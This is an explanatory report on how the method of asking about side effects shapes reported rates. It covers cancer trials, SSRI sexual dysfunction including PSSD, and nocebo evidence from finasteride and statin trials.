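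The widest gap, for inflammation of the mouth, deserves little weight because the questionnaire covered only dry mouth. Clinicians also overestimated some symptoms. Halfway through standard chemotherapy, they recorded nausea in 182 women who reported none and failed to record it in 98 who did report it. Filis and colleagues describe such overestimates as rare, at under 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. The different time periods may again explain the discrepancy.

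### Questions for patients to answer themselves

In *Basch: Patient-reported outcomes data can make cancer drugs safer, more tolerable*, the American oncologist Ethan Basch says he became interested in the problem while running early drug trials. Many of his patients had debilitating side effects, but he could not find them in the trial data, "because we, not the patients, were reporting on the patient experience".

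Between 2008 and 2015, he and his collaborators developed a patients' version of the CTCAE, called PRO-CTCAE, under contract to the US National Cancer Institute. They picked 78 symptoms that patients could judge for themselves from the 790 events then on the clinicians' list, and wrote 124 questions about them in plain language. They tested the wording in interviews with patients in treatment. The National Cancer Institute describes PRO-CTCAE as a companion to the clinicians' grades, not a replacement.

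Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show how the clinician's grade and the patient's report differ for a sore mouth. The clinician's grade depends on pain, whether the patient can eat, and whether they need a modified diet. On PRO-CTCAE, patients rate how severe the sores were at their worst and how much they interfered with usual activities. A patient could have severe pain and still be eating, so patient and doctor can give different answers without either being wrong.

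Part of the measured disagreement must come from such differences, but recent results suggest that clinicians also miss symptoms. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, published in February 2026, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.15 across 12 symptoms, and patients reported every one more often than physicians did. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. A second statistic, less prone to this problem, showed better agreement, but it was still only poor to moderate for most symptoms.

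*Illustrative Integration of Patient-Reported Outcomes Version of the Common Terminology Criteria*, from July 2026, describes the first four patients in an early trial to find a safe dose. For all four, at least one symptom seemed worse in their own answers than in the clinicians' records. One patient rated the severity of their dry mouth as 3, but the clinicians had not recorded the symptom. Four patients are too few to estimate a rate, but dose decisions in such trials are based on groups of this size.

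The obvious remedy is to show clinicians the patients' answers before they grade symptoms. *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data* (Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach, which analysed 1,013 patients from 11 hospitals in ten countries. Patients answered 46 questions from EORTC, a European cancer research organisation, rather than PRO-CTCAE. On the same day, two clinicians independently graded 17 symptoms. For half of the patients, the clinicians could see the answers on screen, with red bars marking the more serious problems.

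The measure of success was how consistently the two clinicians ranked patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Consistency improved for 13 of the 17 symptoms when the clinicians saw the answers. It rose most for memory problems, from 0.47 to 0.64, but fell for diarrhoea, from 0.76 to 0.69. The share of patients to whom both clinicians gave identical grades for memory rose only from 72 percent without the answers to 73 percent with them.

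The clearer change was in how often the clinicians noticed a problem. Both found no significant insomnia in 38 percent of patients when they graded without the answer sheet, and in 28 percent when they had it. Without it, they were probably missing real sleep problems, but the trial can't prove this, because two people who read the same answers will tend to agree whether or not the answers are right.

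### The case for clinical judgement

Clinicians can argue that they are right to leave out some symptoms because the drug may not have caused them. Cancer itself causes tiredness, pain and loss of appetite, and a doctor may be better able than the patient to judge which symptoms come from the drug. ESMO's *Clinical Trial Toxicity Reporting by Investigators May Not Reflect Patients' Viewpoint* (2017) reports that a discussant at a European cancer congress contrasted this view with the opposite one, that patients are right by definition because nobody else can know what they feel.

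Di Maio and colleagues cite an earlier study by Basch that gives the doctors some support. In it, patients and clinicians agreed poorly on symptoms that the disease usually causes, but fairly well on likely side effects. However, the clinicians knew that researchers would check their reports against the patients', so they may have taken more care than usual.

The idea that doctors leave out symptoms because they attribute them to the cancer does not explain the underreporting well in the three trials that Di Maio and colleagues analysed. Cancer does not normally make hair fall out, yet doctors missed hair loss in 65 percent of the patients who reported it. They also overlooked loss of appetite about as often in early breast cancer as in advanced lung cancer, where the disease is a much more likely cause. In the trial that Filis and colleagues studied, surgeons had already removed the tumours,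 so the cancer was less likely to be causing symptoms.

Doctors are also not very good at judging whether a drug caused a symptom. *Adverse event (AE) attribution in symptom intervention and cancer prevention trials* (2016) cites an analysis by Hillman and colleagues of two placebo-controlled cancer trials, in which clinicians attributed half of the adverse events in the placebo groups to the study drug. Trials compare groups to determine which symptoms the drug causes, so a doctor who leaves out symptoms that seem unrelated has prejudged the result, possibly wrongly.

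A better defence is that doctors filter out trivial symptoms, though they miss some severe ones too. In the African trials, checklists and interviews turned up extra adverse events, but staff rated all of these as mild and unlikely to be due to the drug. One clinician there warned that pressing people hard for symptoms "could generate a lot of irrelevant grade 1 stuff". The cancer doctors, too, were more likely to record a symptom when the patient had answered "very much", but they still missed half of the patients with the worst loss of appetite. Some of the African clinicians also pointed out that even mild symptoms can matter if they make people stop taking their tablets.

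Some evidence supports the complaint about time. *The impact of systematic assessment for adverse events on unscheduled hospital utilization* cites a study of 604 women with breast cancer in which patients and physicians disagreed more at hospitals that had enrolled more patients. This suggests that busy doctors miss more. Letting patients fill in a form while they wait could save doctors time, although someone still has to read the answers.

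Patients don't always fill in the form, either. In the trial that Filis and colleagues studied, 23 to 29 percent of the women whose side effects clinicians had graded at a given point had no matching questionnaire. In Di Maio's three trials, patients without usable data for the comparison were less likely to be fully active than the rest. If illness keeps people from answering, a trial that relied on questionnaires alone would have the least data on the sickest patients.

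## What happened with antidepressants and sexual side effects?

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most commonly prescribed antidepressants, include fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft), paroxetine and citalopram. They raise the level of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Early US prescribing information listed rates of sexual side effects that were mostly below 10%. Psychiatrists who asked their patients directly found sexual problems in more than half of them, so open questions had clearly missed many cases. But depression also causes sexual problems, and only a comparison with placebo can show how many of the extra cases come from the drugs.

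### The rates in the prescribing information

*Incidence of Sexual Side Effects in Refractory Depression* (Landén, Högberg and Thase, 2005) quotes the official US figures from a 2002 compendium. In those figures, 1.1 percent of women taking citalopram had anorgasmia (inability to reach orgasm) and 1.3 percent had reduced desire. Among men taking it, 3.8 percent had abnormal ejaculation and 6.1 percent had reduced desire. For paroxetine, 2 percent of women had anorgasmia, 13 percent of men had delayed ejaculation, and 3 percent of patients of both sexes had reduced desire.

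The figures came from trials that companies ran before the drugs went on sale. Staff in such trials typically asked open questions, which trialists preferred because they don't lead the patient and tend not to bring up trivial complaints. The 13 percent for paroxetine shows that these questions did detect some sexual side effects. Delayed ejaculation is fairly abrupt and hard for a man to miss, whereas desire can fade gradually, and a depressed patient may blame the depression for that.

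By 2005, according to Landén and colleagues, doctors increasingly recognised that the true rates were "several orders of magnitude higher". That can't be literally true, because increasing the 1.1 percent rate for women by even two orders of magnitude would give 110 percent. People usually explained the gap by saying that sex is private, so patients and doctors avoid the subject. But Landén and colleagues noted that few researchers had tested whether direct questions detected more side effects.

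### Direct questions in Spanish clinics

*SSRI-induced sexual dysfunction* (Montejo-González, Llorca and colleagues, 1997) was one of the first large comparisons. It covered 344 outpatients on fluoxetine, fluvoxamine, paroxetine or sertraline, all of whom had reported normal sexual function before starting the drug. Fourteen percent told their physician about a sexual problem without being asked. When physicians asked about desire, orgasm, ejaculation, erection and general satisfaction, 58 percent reported a problem.

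The study had no placebo group, but other findings in it suggest that the drugs caused the dysfunction. Patients on higher doses had more dysfunction, and sexual function improved substantially when doctors lowered the dose or stopped the drug. Twelve of 15 patients who switched to moclobemide, an antidepressant that works differently, recovered completely. These patients knew that they had switched, so hope may have contributed to their recovery. Time alone probably doesn't explain it, because 81 percent of the patients with dysfunction showed no improvement within six months. Twelve men had suffered from premature ejaculation before treatment, despite the study's rule against earlier sexual problems, and were happy to keep the delayed ejaculation they had on the drugs.

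The Spanish group kept enrolling patients until February 2000. *Incidence of Sexual Dysfunction Associated With Antidepressant Agents* (Montejo, Llorca and colleagues, 2001) reports on 1,022 outpatients, some of whom may also have been in the earlier study. Trained psychiatrists used a seven-item questionnaire at clinic visits and found some sexual dysfunction in 604 patients (59 percent). Only 20 percent had reported it spontaneously. That seems to mean 20 percent of the patients with dysfunction, not of all 1,022, because the paper adds that the other 80 percent would have gone undiagnosed without the questionnaire.

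The rate of sexual side effects was 73 percent for citalopram, 71 percent for paroxetine and 58 percent for fluoxetine. It was much lower for three drugs that act on the brain in other ways: 24 percent for mirtazapine, 8 percent for nefazodone and 4 percent (one patient in 26) for moclobemide. This difference is evidence that the questionnaire wasn't merely prompting patients to report problems, since it should then have had the same effect on patients taking moclobemide.

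The comparison has weaknesses, however. The psychiatrists chose each patient's drug, so they knew what it was when they asked the questions. They may have expected sexual side effects from SSRIs and questioned those patients more closely. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold nefazodone, supported the symposium where the group presented the results. The entry criteria also include "occurrence of sexual dysfunction" within two months of starting the drug, which would have produced a rate of 100 percent if applied strictly. This may be an error in the write-up, but if some clinics did favour patients who already had sexual problems, 59 percent is too high.

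### Two questions to the same patients

Landén and colleagues asked the same people both an open question and direct questions. Their 119 patients, 82 women and 37 men, had joined a trial at 12 centres in Sweden and one in Norway because citalopram or paroxetine had not relieved their depression. The trial tested whether adding buspirone would help, but the main figures on sexual problems were collected before anyone received it.

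Staff first asked something like "Have you felt different in any way since you started the new treatment?" They then went through the UKU Side Effect Rating Scale, a structured interview with items on desire, orgasm and, for men, ejaculation. Staff rated each item from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe).

| | Open question | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Women (82) | 2 (2%) | 29 (35%) |
| Men (37) | 5 (14%) | 20 (54%) |
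| All patients (119) | 7 (6%) | 49 (41%) |

The method changed the comparison between men and women as well as the overall rate. Men seemed to have sexual side effects more than five times as often as women when patients were asked an open question, but only about one and a half times as often when the scale was used.

Some of the problems that patients kept to themselves were moderate or severe. The paper gives every patient's ratings for desire and orgasm. A count from these ratings shows that 15 of the 49 patients had nothing worse than a mild problem. The other 34 had at least one moderate or severe problem, and 12 of them had a severe one. Only seven patients had spoken up. Even if those seven were the worst affected, at least 27 people with moderate or severe problems had not mentioned them, including at least five with severe ones.

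The wording of the open question may explain some of this, because it referred to change since a "new treatment", while the scale covered the symptom itself. Half of the patients had been taking their SSRI for 140 days or more, so a woman whose desire had disappeared in the first month could truthfully answer that nothing had changed lately.

### Why 41 percent is not the drug's share

The 41 percent may include sexual problems that the drugs did not cause. Every patient was taking an SSRI, so the study has no rate without the drug to subtract. Every patient was also still depressed, and depression alone often causes sexual problems. In the 2001 Spanish paper, Montejo and colleagues cite research on people with major depression before treatment, in which about 40 percent of men and 50 percent of women reported reduced desire and trouble with arousal, and 15 to 20 percent had problems with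 orgasm. In the Scandinavian trial, 35 percent of patients had reduced desire and 26 percent had trouble with orgasm. Comparing such different studies is risky, but on these numbers depression could account for all of the reduced desire and over half of the orgasm problems.

Landén and colleagues disagree, and attribute most of the dysfunction to the drugs. One of their arguments is that patients with worse depression did not have more sexual problems. But sexual problems were also unrelated to the dose of the SSRI and to its level in the blood, which by the same reasoning would mean the drug was not the cause. They suggest that nearly everyone had enough of the drug in their blood to cause the effect, but one could equally say that nearly everyone was depressed enough to have sexual problems.

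Their other argument uses the 60 patients who took a placebo alongside their SSRI for four weeks. If depression were causing the sexual problems, they should have receded in patients whose mood improved. The number with sexual problems fell from nine to five among the 28 who improved, and from 11 to nine among the 32 who did not. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which they take as evidence that depression was not the cause. But with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the larger fall was in the group that improved. The study is good evidence that asking patients only an open-ended question misses sexual problems, but it cannot show how many of those problems the drug caused.

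### Is embarrassment the reason?

Rabkin and colleagues (1992), in *General versus systematic inquiry about emergent clinical events with SAFTEE*, compared a general inquiry with a structured interview developed by the US National Institute of Mental Health and found no selective under-reporting of sexual symptoms. If patients kept quiet because they were embarrassed, sexual symptoms should have gone unreported more often than others.

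Patients would probably leave many sexual side effects unmentioned even if the subject were no more embarrassing than coughing. In the first Spanish study, volunteered reports found about a quarter as many patients as direct questions did. The share was about the same for coughs in the Norwegian trial of blood-pressure drugs. The gap was wider in the Scandinavian antidepressant trial, especially among women, so embarrassment may well add to the underreporting.

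Privacy seems to increase reporting in some settings. Landén and colleagues cite a study of a blood-pressure drug in which 10 percent of patients volunteered a sexual problem, 26 percent reported one in a systematic interview, and 47 percent did so on a questionnaire they filled in privately.

A trial by Monteiro and colleagues (1987) had the opposite result. It compared clomipramine, an older antidepressant with a strong effect on serotonin, with placebo in 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a structured interview, nearly all of the 24 clomipramine patients who had previously had normal orgasms reported partial or total anorgasmia, while none of the nine comparable patients on placebo did. According to Landén and colleagues, Monteiro and colleagues concluded that questionnaires were no better than spontaneous reports at revealing such problems. This suggests that a questionnaire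 isn't always enough. An interviewer can explain a question and follow up on the answer, while a patient filling in a form may skip or misread an item. The placebo group was tiny, but a difference between nearly all and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Do patients speak up more than they used to?

Volunteered reports seem to have become more common. In *A Real-World Study on Antidepressant-Associated Sexual Dysfunction in 2144 Outpatients* (Montejo, Calama and colleagues, 2019), 41 percent of Spanish patients had reported a sexual problem spontaneously. *Frequency of Sexual Dysfunction in Patients Treated with Desvenlafaxine* (Montejo, Becker and colleagues, 2019) describes a rise in spontaneous reporting from 14 percent in 1997 to 20 percent in 2001 and 44 percent in 2019, though the last figure is slightly higher than the 41 percent published in the outpatient study. The desvenlafaxine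 paper suggests that patients and doctors had become more aware of the problem.

The three percentages are not quite comparable, because the 14 and 41 percent seem to be shares of all patients and the 20 percent a share of those with dysfunction. The table makes them comparable and adds the Scandinavian trial and a French study of 4,557 depressed patients by Bonierbale and colleagues (2003), which Landén and colleagues cite. The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that everyone who volunteered a problem also confirmed it when asked.

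| Study | Volunteered, or told in answer to an open question | Found by direct questions | Share of affected patients who spoke up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montejo-González and colleagues, 1997 | 14% | 58% | 24% |
| Montejo and colleagues, 2001 | 12% | 59% | 20% |
| Bonierbale and colleagues, 2003 | 35% | 69% | 51% |
| Landén and colleagues, 2005 | 6% | 41% | 14% |
| Montejo and colleagues, 2019 | 41% | 79% | 51% |

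Measured this way, unprompted reporting did not rise between 1997 and 2001, and French patients in 2003 were as likely to volunteer their side effects as Spanish patients in 2019. Awareness probably grew in Spain, but differences between countries, clinics and kinds of patient seem to matter as much as the date. Even in the groups that volunteered most often, about half of the affected patients mentioned their side effects only when asked.

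The desvenlafaxine study included 45 patients whose doctors were changing their antidepressant because it had caused sexual problems. Only 35 percent of these patients had brought up the subject themselves, so the doctors must have found out about most of the others by asking.

### What placebo-controlled trials add

A trial with a placebo group can separate the drug's effect from that of the illness if researchers ask both groups about sex in the same way. *Sexual dysfunction associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in adults with depression* (Ferraz, Kuyunga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 such trials, published between 1990 and 2014. Three of the 13 list the same 684 patients in the same three groups, so they are probably reports of one trial.

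The clearest result concerns orgasm. Ferraz and colleagues could combine only three trials, each of which compared an SSRI with placebo and with bupropion, an antidepressant that has little effect on serotonin. None of the patients had an orgasm problem at the start. After eight weeks, 131 of 391 patients (33.5 percent) on an SSRI had developed one, compared with 40 of 397 (10.1 percent) on placebo. The risk ratio was 3.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 4.6.

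The risk difference is 23 percentage points, so the drug caused orgasm problems in roughly 23 of every 100 patients who took it. Among SSRI patients who develop these problems, the drug is probably responsible in about seven of every ten (23.4 divided by 33.5, or 70 percent).

The results for desire are harder to interpret. The table shows the share of patients in each of the three trials who had a desire problem at the start and after eight weeks.

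| Trial | Orgasm problems at 8 weeks, SSRI | Orgasm problems at 8 weeks, placebo | Desire problems, SSRI | Desire problems, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine (Coleman, 2001) | 31% | 10% | 23% → 24% | 14% → 13% |
| Sertraline (Coleman, 1999) | 36% | 14% | 31% → 30% | 33% → 19% |
| Sertraline (Croft, 1999) | 42% | 9% | 43% → 28% | 46% → 31% |

In Croft's trial, desire recovered equally in both groups, presumably because the depression was lifting. In the earlier of Coleman's two trials, it recovered on placebo but not on sertraline. If that difference is real, the drug did harm by holding back a recovery. Counting only new or worsening symptoms would miss this harm, because the patients on sertraline ended up about where they began. When Ferraz and colleagues pooled the data, the rate of problems with desire was 1.4 times as high on SSRIs as on placebo, but the confidence interval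 ran from 0.9 to 2.1, so the drugs may have no effect on desire or may double the rate of problems.

Sixty-one percent of patients on SSRIs were satisfied with their sex lives, compared with 73 percent on placebo. The review describes this as a 21 percent increase in the risk of dissatisfaction. That understates the increase, because 39 percent of patients on SSRIs were dissatisfied compared with 27 percent on placebo, which is nearly half again as many.

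These three trials still fall short of the ideal because their investigators judged sexual dysfunction by the criteria in the American psychiatric manual, DSM-IV, instead of using a validated scale. A validated scale is a questionnaire that researchers have checked against other measures. However, the results from validated scales are mixed.

Ferraz and colleagues pooled two trials that used the Changes in Sexual Functioning Questionnaire, a validated 14-item scale. After eight weeks, patients on the drugs scored slightly worse than those on placebo, by 1.1 points among men and 1.7 among women, but neither difference was statistically significant. In one of the trials, 80 percent of patients already met the scale's definition of sexual dysfunction before treatment, so few could newly develop it. The scale's total score also combines desire, arousal and orgasm, so an improvement in desire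 as depression lifts can hide a loss of orgasm.

A second scale, the Arizona Sexual Experiences Scale, gave a very different result in a trial in eastern Europe. The estimated probability of new dysfunction over eight weeks was 64 percent on paroxetine and 10 percent on placebo.

Yet the same scale found almost no difference between placebo and desvenlafaxine, which acts on noradrenaline as well as serotonin. The 2019 paper on the drug cites a pooled analysis of three trials in which 54 percent of patients on 50 milligrams a day, 47 percent on 100 milligrams and 49 percent on placebo had sexual dysfunction. The registration trials, which may have counted only volunteered complaints according to the paper, found much lower rates but a clearer difference from placebo, with erectile dysfunction in 7 percent of men on the drug and 1 percent on placebo. Some of those men took up to 400 milligrams,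 so comparing the two sets of trials is not a fair test of the two methods. Still, the 54 percent figure alone would make desvenlafaxine seem far more harmful to sexual function than the volunteered reports suggest, even though sexual dysfunction was nearly as common on placebo.

The best estimate is therefore that SSRIs add about 20 to 30 percentage points to the rate of trouble with orgasm, and have a smaller, less certain effect on desire. The orgasm figure is well below the 58 or 59 percent in the Spanish studies, though those counted any sexual problem. It is far above the 1 or 2 percent of women with anorgasmia in the early prescribing information.

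The US prescribing information for vortioxetine, a newer antidepressant, gives both the rate of sexual problems that patients volunteered and the rate found by questionnaire. Having both figures lets a doctor see how much the rate depends on the method and compare the drug with placebo by each. It also makes comparisons with older drugs easy to get wrong. Comparing a questionnaire rate for vortioxetine with a volunteered rate for citalopram would make vortioxetine look worse, although Siladji, Maletin and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dysfunction associated with antidepressants and antipsychotics*, rank it among the antidepressants with relatively few sexual side effects. They note that sexual function improved in patients who switched to it from an SSRI.

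### Problems that continue after the drug is stopped

Sexual side effects usually go away when patients stop taking the drug. Some people report that theirs persisted, or that new problems began after they stopped, and they call the condition post-SSRI sexual dysfunction, or PSSD. Typical complaints are numb genitals, weak or absent orgasms, and loss of desire. The term arose in online groups in the early 2000s, according to *What we know about sexual function after antidepressants* (Abels, 2026). Neither the DSM nor the World Health Organization's manual recognises PSSD as a diagnosis, although the current DSM mentions that sexual dysfunction from these drugs may persist in some cases.

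Ordinary antidepressant trials can't detect sexual side effects that persist after patients stop the drug, however carefully staff ask about them. The trials that Ferraz and colleagues reviewed had a median treatment period of eight weeks. If staff ask their last question while the patient is still taking the tablets, they can't distinguish a problem that will be gone in two weeks from one that will last for years.

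Campaigners cite two estimates of how often sexual dysfunction persists after people stop taking SSRIs, and the estimates differ nearly thirty-fold. Medsafe's *Update on sexual dysfunction (post SSRI sexual dysfunction, PSSD)* (2026), a paper by New Zealand's drug regulator, describes both. The lower one comes from Israeli health records. Among 866 men who had taken an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, four (0.46 percent) developed erectile dysfunction on the drug and still had it after stopping. The researchers identified erectile dysfunction from prescriptions for drugs such as Viagra. This is passive detection, because the study counted a man only if he told a doctor and accepted treatment. It would have missed a man with numb genitals but normal erections, and it did not include women.

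The high estimate comes from an online survey of young people from sexual and gender minorities in Canada and the United States. Those who had taken psychiatric drugs answered questions about a list of symptoms. Of 707 who had taken antidepressants, 93 (13 percent) reported genital numbness that continued after they stopped. Of about 100 who had taken only other psychiatric drugs, one reported this. The survey was not advertised as a study of side effects, which reduces the risk that it attracted mainly people with complaints. But the comparison group was very small, participants diagnosed themselves, and about a quarter of the sample had received hormone treatment, which can affect sexual function.

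The studies probably disagree in part because some waited for patients to report side effects and others asked about them. They also looked for different symptoms in very different people, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from whether patients were asked.

Establishing the cause is harder still, because depression can return after treatment and it reduces sexual desire. Genital numbness is the strongest clue to a drug effect, because it is not a usual symptom of depression or anxiety. Jonathan Alpert, a psychiatrist whom Abels interviewed, said that most studies were not designed to assess patients' underlying conditions.

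A trial could help by measuring sexual function before the first dose, then questioning both groups again some months after the last one. It would not need to be very large to distinguish the two estimates. If 391 people took an SSRI, as in the three pooled trials on orgasm, and later stopped, about two would have lasting sexual problems at a rate of 0.46 percent, and about fifty would at a rate of 13 percent.

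Meanwhile, regulators have relied largely on individual reports, which depend on someone linking the problem to a drug the patient no longer takes. By 2021, the Dutch reporting centre had received 86 reports of sexual problems that continued after stopping an SSRI, 80 of them from patients. Medsafe suggests that patients may not have told their doctors, or that doctors may not have known of the problem. Health Canada examined 58 case reports in 2021 and judged 43 to be possibly linked to the drugs, but could neither confirm nor rule out that the drugs were the cause. It still decided to work with manufacturers on a warning. In 2024, the Australian regulator extended its warning to all SSRIs and the related drugs that also act on noradrenaline. It believed persistent dysfunction was rare but acknowledged that patients probably under-report it and that nobody knows how common it is.

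In October 2026 the British regulator went further and announced a boxed warning in patient leaflets, a patient card, and a separate safety leaflet due in 2027, as part of measures that also cover suicidal thoughts (MHRA, *Antidepressants*, 2026). The leaflets for some antidepressants will include the term PSSD. The regulator stresses that the risk is not new. It tells doctors to raise it with patients when they start an antidepressant, change the dose, or have their next review, so patients no longer have to bring it up themselves. New Zealand's data sheets for most of these drugs already mention long-lasting sexual dysfunction, but not the name PSSD. In June 2026 Medsafe asked its advisory committee whether the evidence was strong enough to change them.

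## Are the extra side effects found by checklists caused by the drug?

Some of the extra side effects are caused by the drug, but people taking a placebo can also report many complaints when given a checklist. In the saw palmetto experiment, men on placebo reported 238 events on the checklist. If they had been taking a new drug in a study without a placebo group, the drug would have seemed to cause side effects in 77 percent of them.

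An extra report from a patient on a real drug can have three sources, which only comparisons between groups can tell apart. The drug may have caused a symptom that she would not otherwise have mentioned. She may have an ordinary symptom, such as a headache, that she would have had anyway. Or suggestion may have contributed, either by causing the symptom (she expects nausea and starts to feel sick) or by changing how she explains it (she has often felt slightly sick and now blames the tablets).

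### Ordinary symptoms

Healthy people have many symptoms. Allen and colleagues report that when Spilker and Kessler gave pharmacy staff and students a checklist, the most common complaints were fatigue, headache and a blocked nose. On a blank form, the most common were headache, back or muscle pain, and a blocked nose. Fatigue probably missed that top three because few people think of it as a symptom until someone asks.

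The experiment with pentagastrin, the stomach stimulant, gives a rough idea of how much such symptoms can add. Medical students who received the drug described 2.1 sensations on average in answer to the open question, and 3.2 when the observer asked about particular symptoms. Those who received salt water described none at first and then one each. The specific questions therefore added about one symptom per student in both groups, and the difference between the groups stayed at about two. These averages are imprecise because the experiment had only 24 students, but they show that the extra reports may be mostly background symptoms even when the drug plainly has side effects.

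### What patients on placebo report

About half of placebo patients report an adverse event, according to the median in *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2018), which covers 20 reviews and some 250,000 people on placebo. About one in 20 dropped out of their trial because of such events.

The side effects that placebo patients report also depend on which drug they might have been taking. *Differences in adverse effect reporting in placebo groups* (Rief et al., 2009) covers 143 antidepressant trials with data from 12,742 patients. Some trials tested SSRIs, and others tested tricyclics, an older class that commonly causes dry mouth, constipation and drowsiness. Dry mouth affected 19 percent of placebo patients in the tricyclic trials and 6 percent in the SSRI trials. The odds ratio was 3.5, meaning that the number of placebo patients with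 dry mouth for each one without it was 3.5 times as high in the tricyclic trials. The odds ratio was 2.7 for both drowsiness and constipation, and 2.3 for sexual problems.

The differences between the two sets of placebo groups remained after the researchers adjusted for various other influences. They concluded that any more thorough questioning in the tricyclic trials did not explain the differences, which they attribute to what patients and investigators expected. Only 21 percent of the 143 trials asked about side effects in a structured way, and those trials found higher rates.

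This seems right for dry mouth and constipation, but a doctor who expects a dry mouth may ask about it in passing, and the trial would still count as unstructured. So the investigators' expectations may have affected the results partly through the questions they asked. The figure for sexual problems is harder to explain by expectation, since SSRIs are at least as well known for causing them as tricyclics are. Perhaps patients in the early SSRI trials had not yet heard of the risk.

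Placebo groups can also show whether structured questions raise the count when no drug is involved, but reviews have had conflicting results. Rief and colleagues found that the odds of a report were 2.6 times as high with structured questions. A review of migraine trials by Amanzio and colleagues (2009), which Howick and colleagues include, compared the methods for 24 types of event and found no statistically significant difference for 21. Of the other three, one was reported more often with structured questions and two with spontaneous reporting.

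The migraine result is weak evidence that the method makes no difference. It compares separate trials, which differed in many ways besides how they asked about side effects, and Howick and colleagues list fewer than 800 placebo patients in them. The randomised saw palmetto experiment found a very large gap between the methods. Two other reviews planned to examine the question or recorded the methods, but neither reported a formal comparison. One dropped the comparison because the trials described their methods so poorly.

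Even a clear increase among placebo patients would not show that checklists create symptoms. A patient who ticks "headache" may have had a real headache she had forgotten. Some researchers in Allen and colleagues' review feared that detailed questions lead suggestible people to report symptoms they do not have. The reviewers found no evidence of this, but the studies were unlikely to provide any without an independent record of patients' symptoms.

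### What a warning does

Better evidence on suggestion comes from studies in which some patients were told about a side effect beforehand and others were not. This happened by accident in a trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. Because hospitals reviewed the trial separately, some patients were told about possible stomach and bowel side effects and others weren't. Howick and colleagues report that six times as many patients withdrew with minor stomach or bowel complaints in the group that was told. Ulcers and bleeding, which doctors diagnosed, were about equally common in both groups.

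Mondaini, Gontero and colleagues (2007) tested the effect of warning patients about side effects in *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects*. They gave finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate, to 120 sexually active men aged 45 to 65 with enlarged prostates and no sexual dysfunction. They told a random half only that it was an "X compound" that worked for their condition. They told the other half the same thing, but added that it could cause erectile dysfunction, reduced desire and problems with ejaculation, and that these were uncommon.

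Among the 107 men who completed the year, 24 of the 55 who had been warned (44 percent) had sexual side effects, compared with eight of the 52 who had not (15 percent). Erectile dysfunction affected 31 percent of the warned men and 10 percent of the unwarned men.

Both groups answered the same direct questions about sex after six months and again after a year, so the method of asking can't explain the gap. The trial also offers some evidence on whether direct questions are themselves suggestive. By the six-month visit, the unwarned men had read questions about erections, ejaculation and desire, which could have suggested such problems to them. Yet Mondaini and colleagues report that the number with sexual problems rose only from six to eight over the next six months, compared with a rise from 20 to 24 in the warned group. This suggests that asking a man whether his erections have changed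 has much less effect than telling him that his tablets may change them.

The trial cannot show whether the warning produced new symptoms or made men notice and report problems they would otherwise have dismissed. It also had no placebo group, so it cannot show how much of the 15 percent was due to finasteride. The drug probably has some effect. *Sexual dysfunction associated with 5α-reductase inhibitors in the treatment of androgenetic alopecia* describes two blinded trials of a lower dose for hair loss. After a year, 1.4 percent of men on the drug had erectile dysfunction, compared with 0.9 percent on placebo, and 1.9 percent had reduced desire, compared with 1.3 percent on placebo.

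Those rates are far below even the unwarned group's 15 percent. According to *Finasteride*, a review of the drug's sexual effects, studies have put the rate of erectile dysfunction between 0.8 and 33 percent. The studies with raised rates either did not measure sexual function before treatment or did not use a validated questionnaire. Differences in what men knew about the drug may also explain some of the range.

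### Statin, placebo and no tablet

The symptoms reported in a placebo group include both ordinary symptoms and those caused by suggestion. To separate the two, researchers need a group that receives no treatment. Howick and colleagues found 15 trials with such a group, in which 4.3 percent of untreated patients and 6.5 percent of placebo patients reported an adverse event. The difference was not quite statistically significant. Fourteen of the 15 trials also came from a review of acupuncture, where a sham needle, unlike a dummy pill, can itself cause pain.

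*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes the SAMSON trial, which made the same comparison within individual patients. Its 60 participants had all stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of intolerable symptoms within two weeks of starting. Each received 12 bottles to use in random order, one per month. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. The patients rated their symptoms daily on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable.

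The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about half of the statin score (8.0 points) was background, another 7.4 points came with taking any tablet, and the last 0.9 came from the statin, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Howard and colleagues report a "nocebo ratio" (the rise in symptoms on placebo divided by the rise on the statin) of 0.90.

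The researchers originally planned to calculate the ratio for each patient and average the results. But when a patient felt much the same on the statin as on nothing, this meant dividing by almost zero, and the average came out at 2.2 with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. On a statistician's advice, they used the pooled scores instead. Changing an analysis like this is normally suspect, but here the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

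The patients' symptoms were real and sometimes unbearable. Patients stopped their tablets early because of them in 22 percent of statin months and 17 percent of placebo months. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days 50 percent of the time after patients stopped the statin, and 60 percent of the time after they stopped the placebo. Doctors often treat recovery after stopping a drug as a sign that the drug caused the symptoms, but SAMSON shows that this sign can be unreliable.

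A larger trial, StatinWISE, switched 200 people between a statin and placebo and also found similar muscle symptoms on both, with average scores of 1.7 out of 10 on the statin and 1.9 on placebo. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares the two trials' designs and points out that StatinWISE had no periods without tablets. The trial therefore can't separate symptoms people would have had anyway from symptoms caused by expecting side effects.

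The 90 percent figure should not be applied to other drugs, or even to everyone on statins. SAMSON's patients had already had a bad experience with statins, which probably made them expect another. They could also see that some bottles were empty, so part of the gap between 8.0 and 15.4 may be relief at having nothing to take. Still, the trial shows that expectation can produce symptoms bad enough to make people stop taking a useful medicine. Some writers call this effect "drucebo" rather than "nocebo" when the tablet contains a real drug, according to *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity*.

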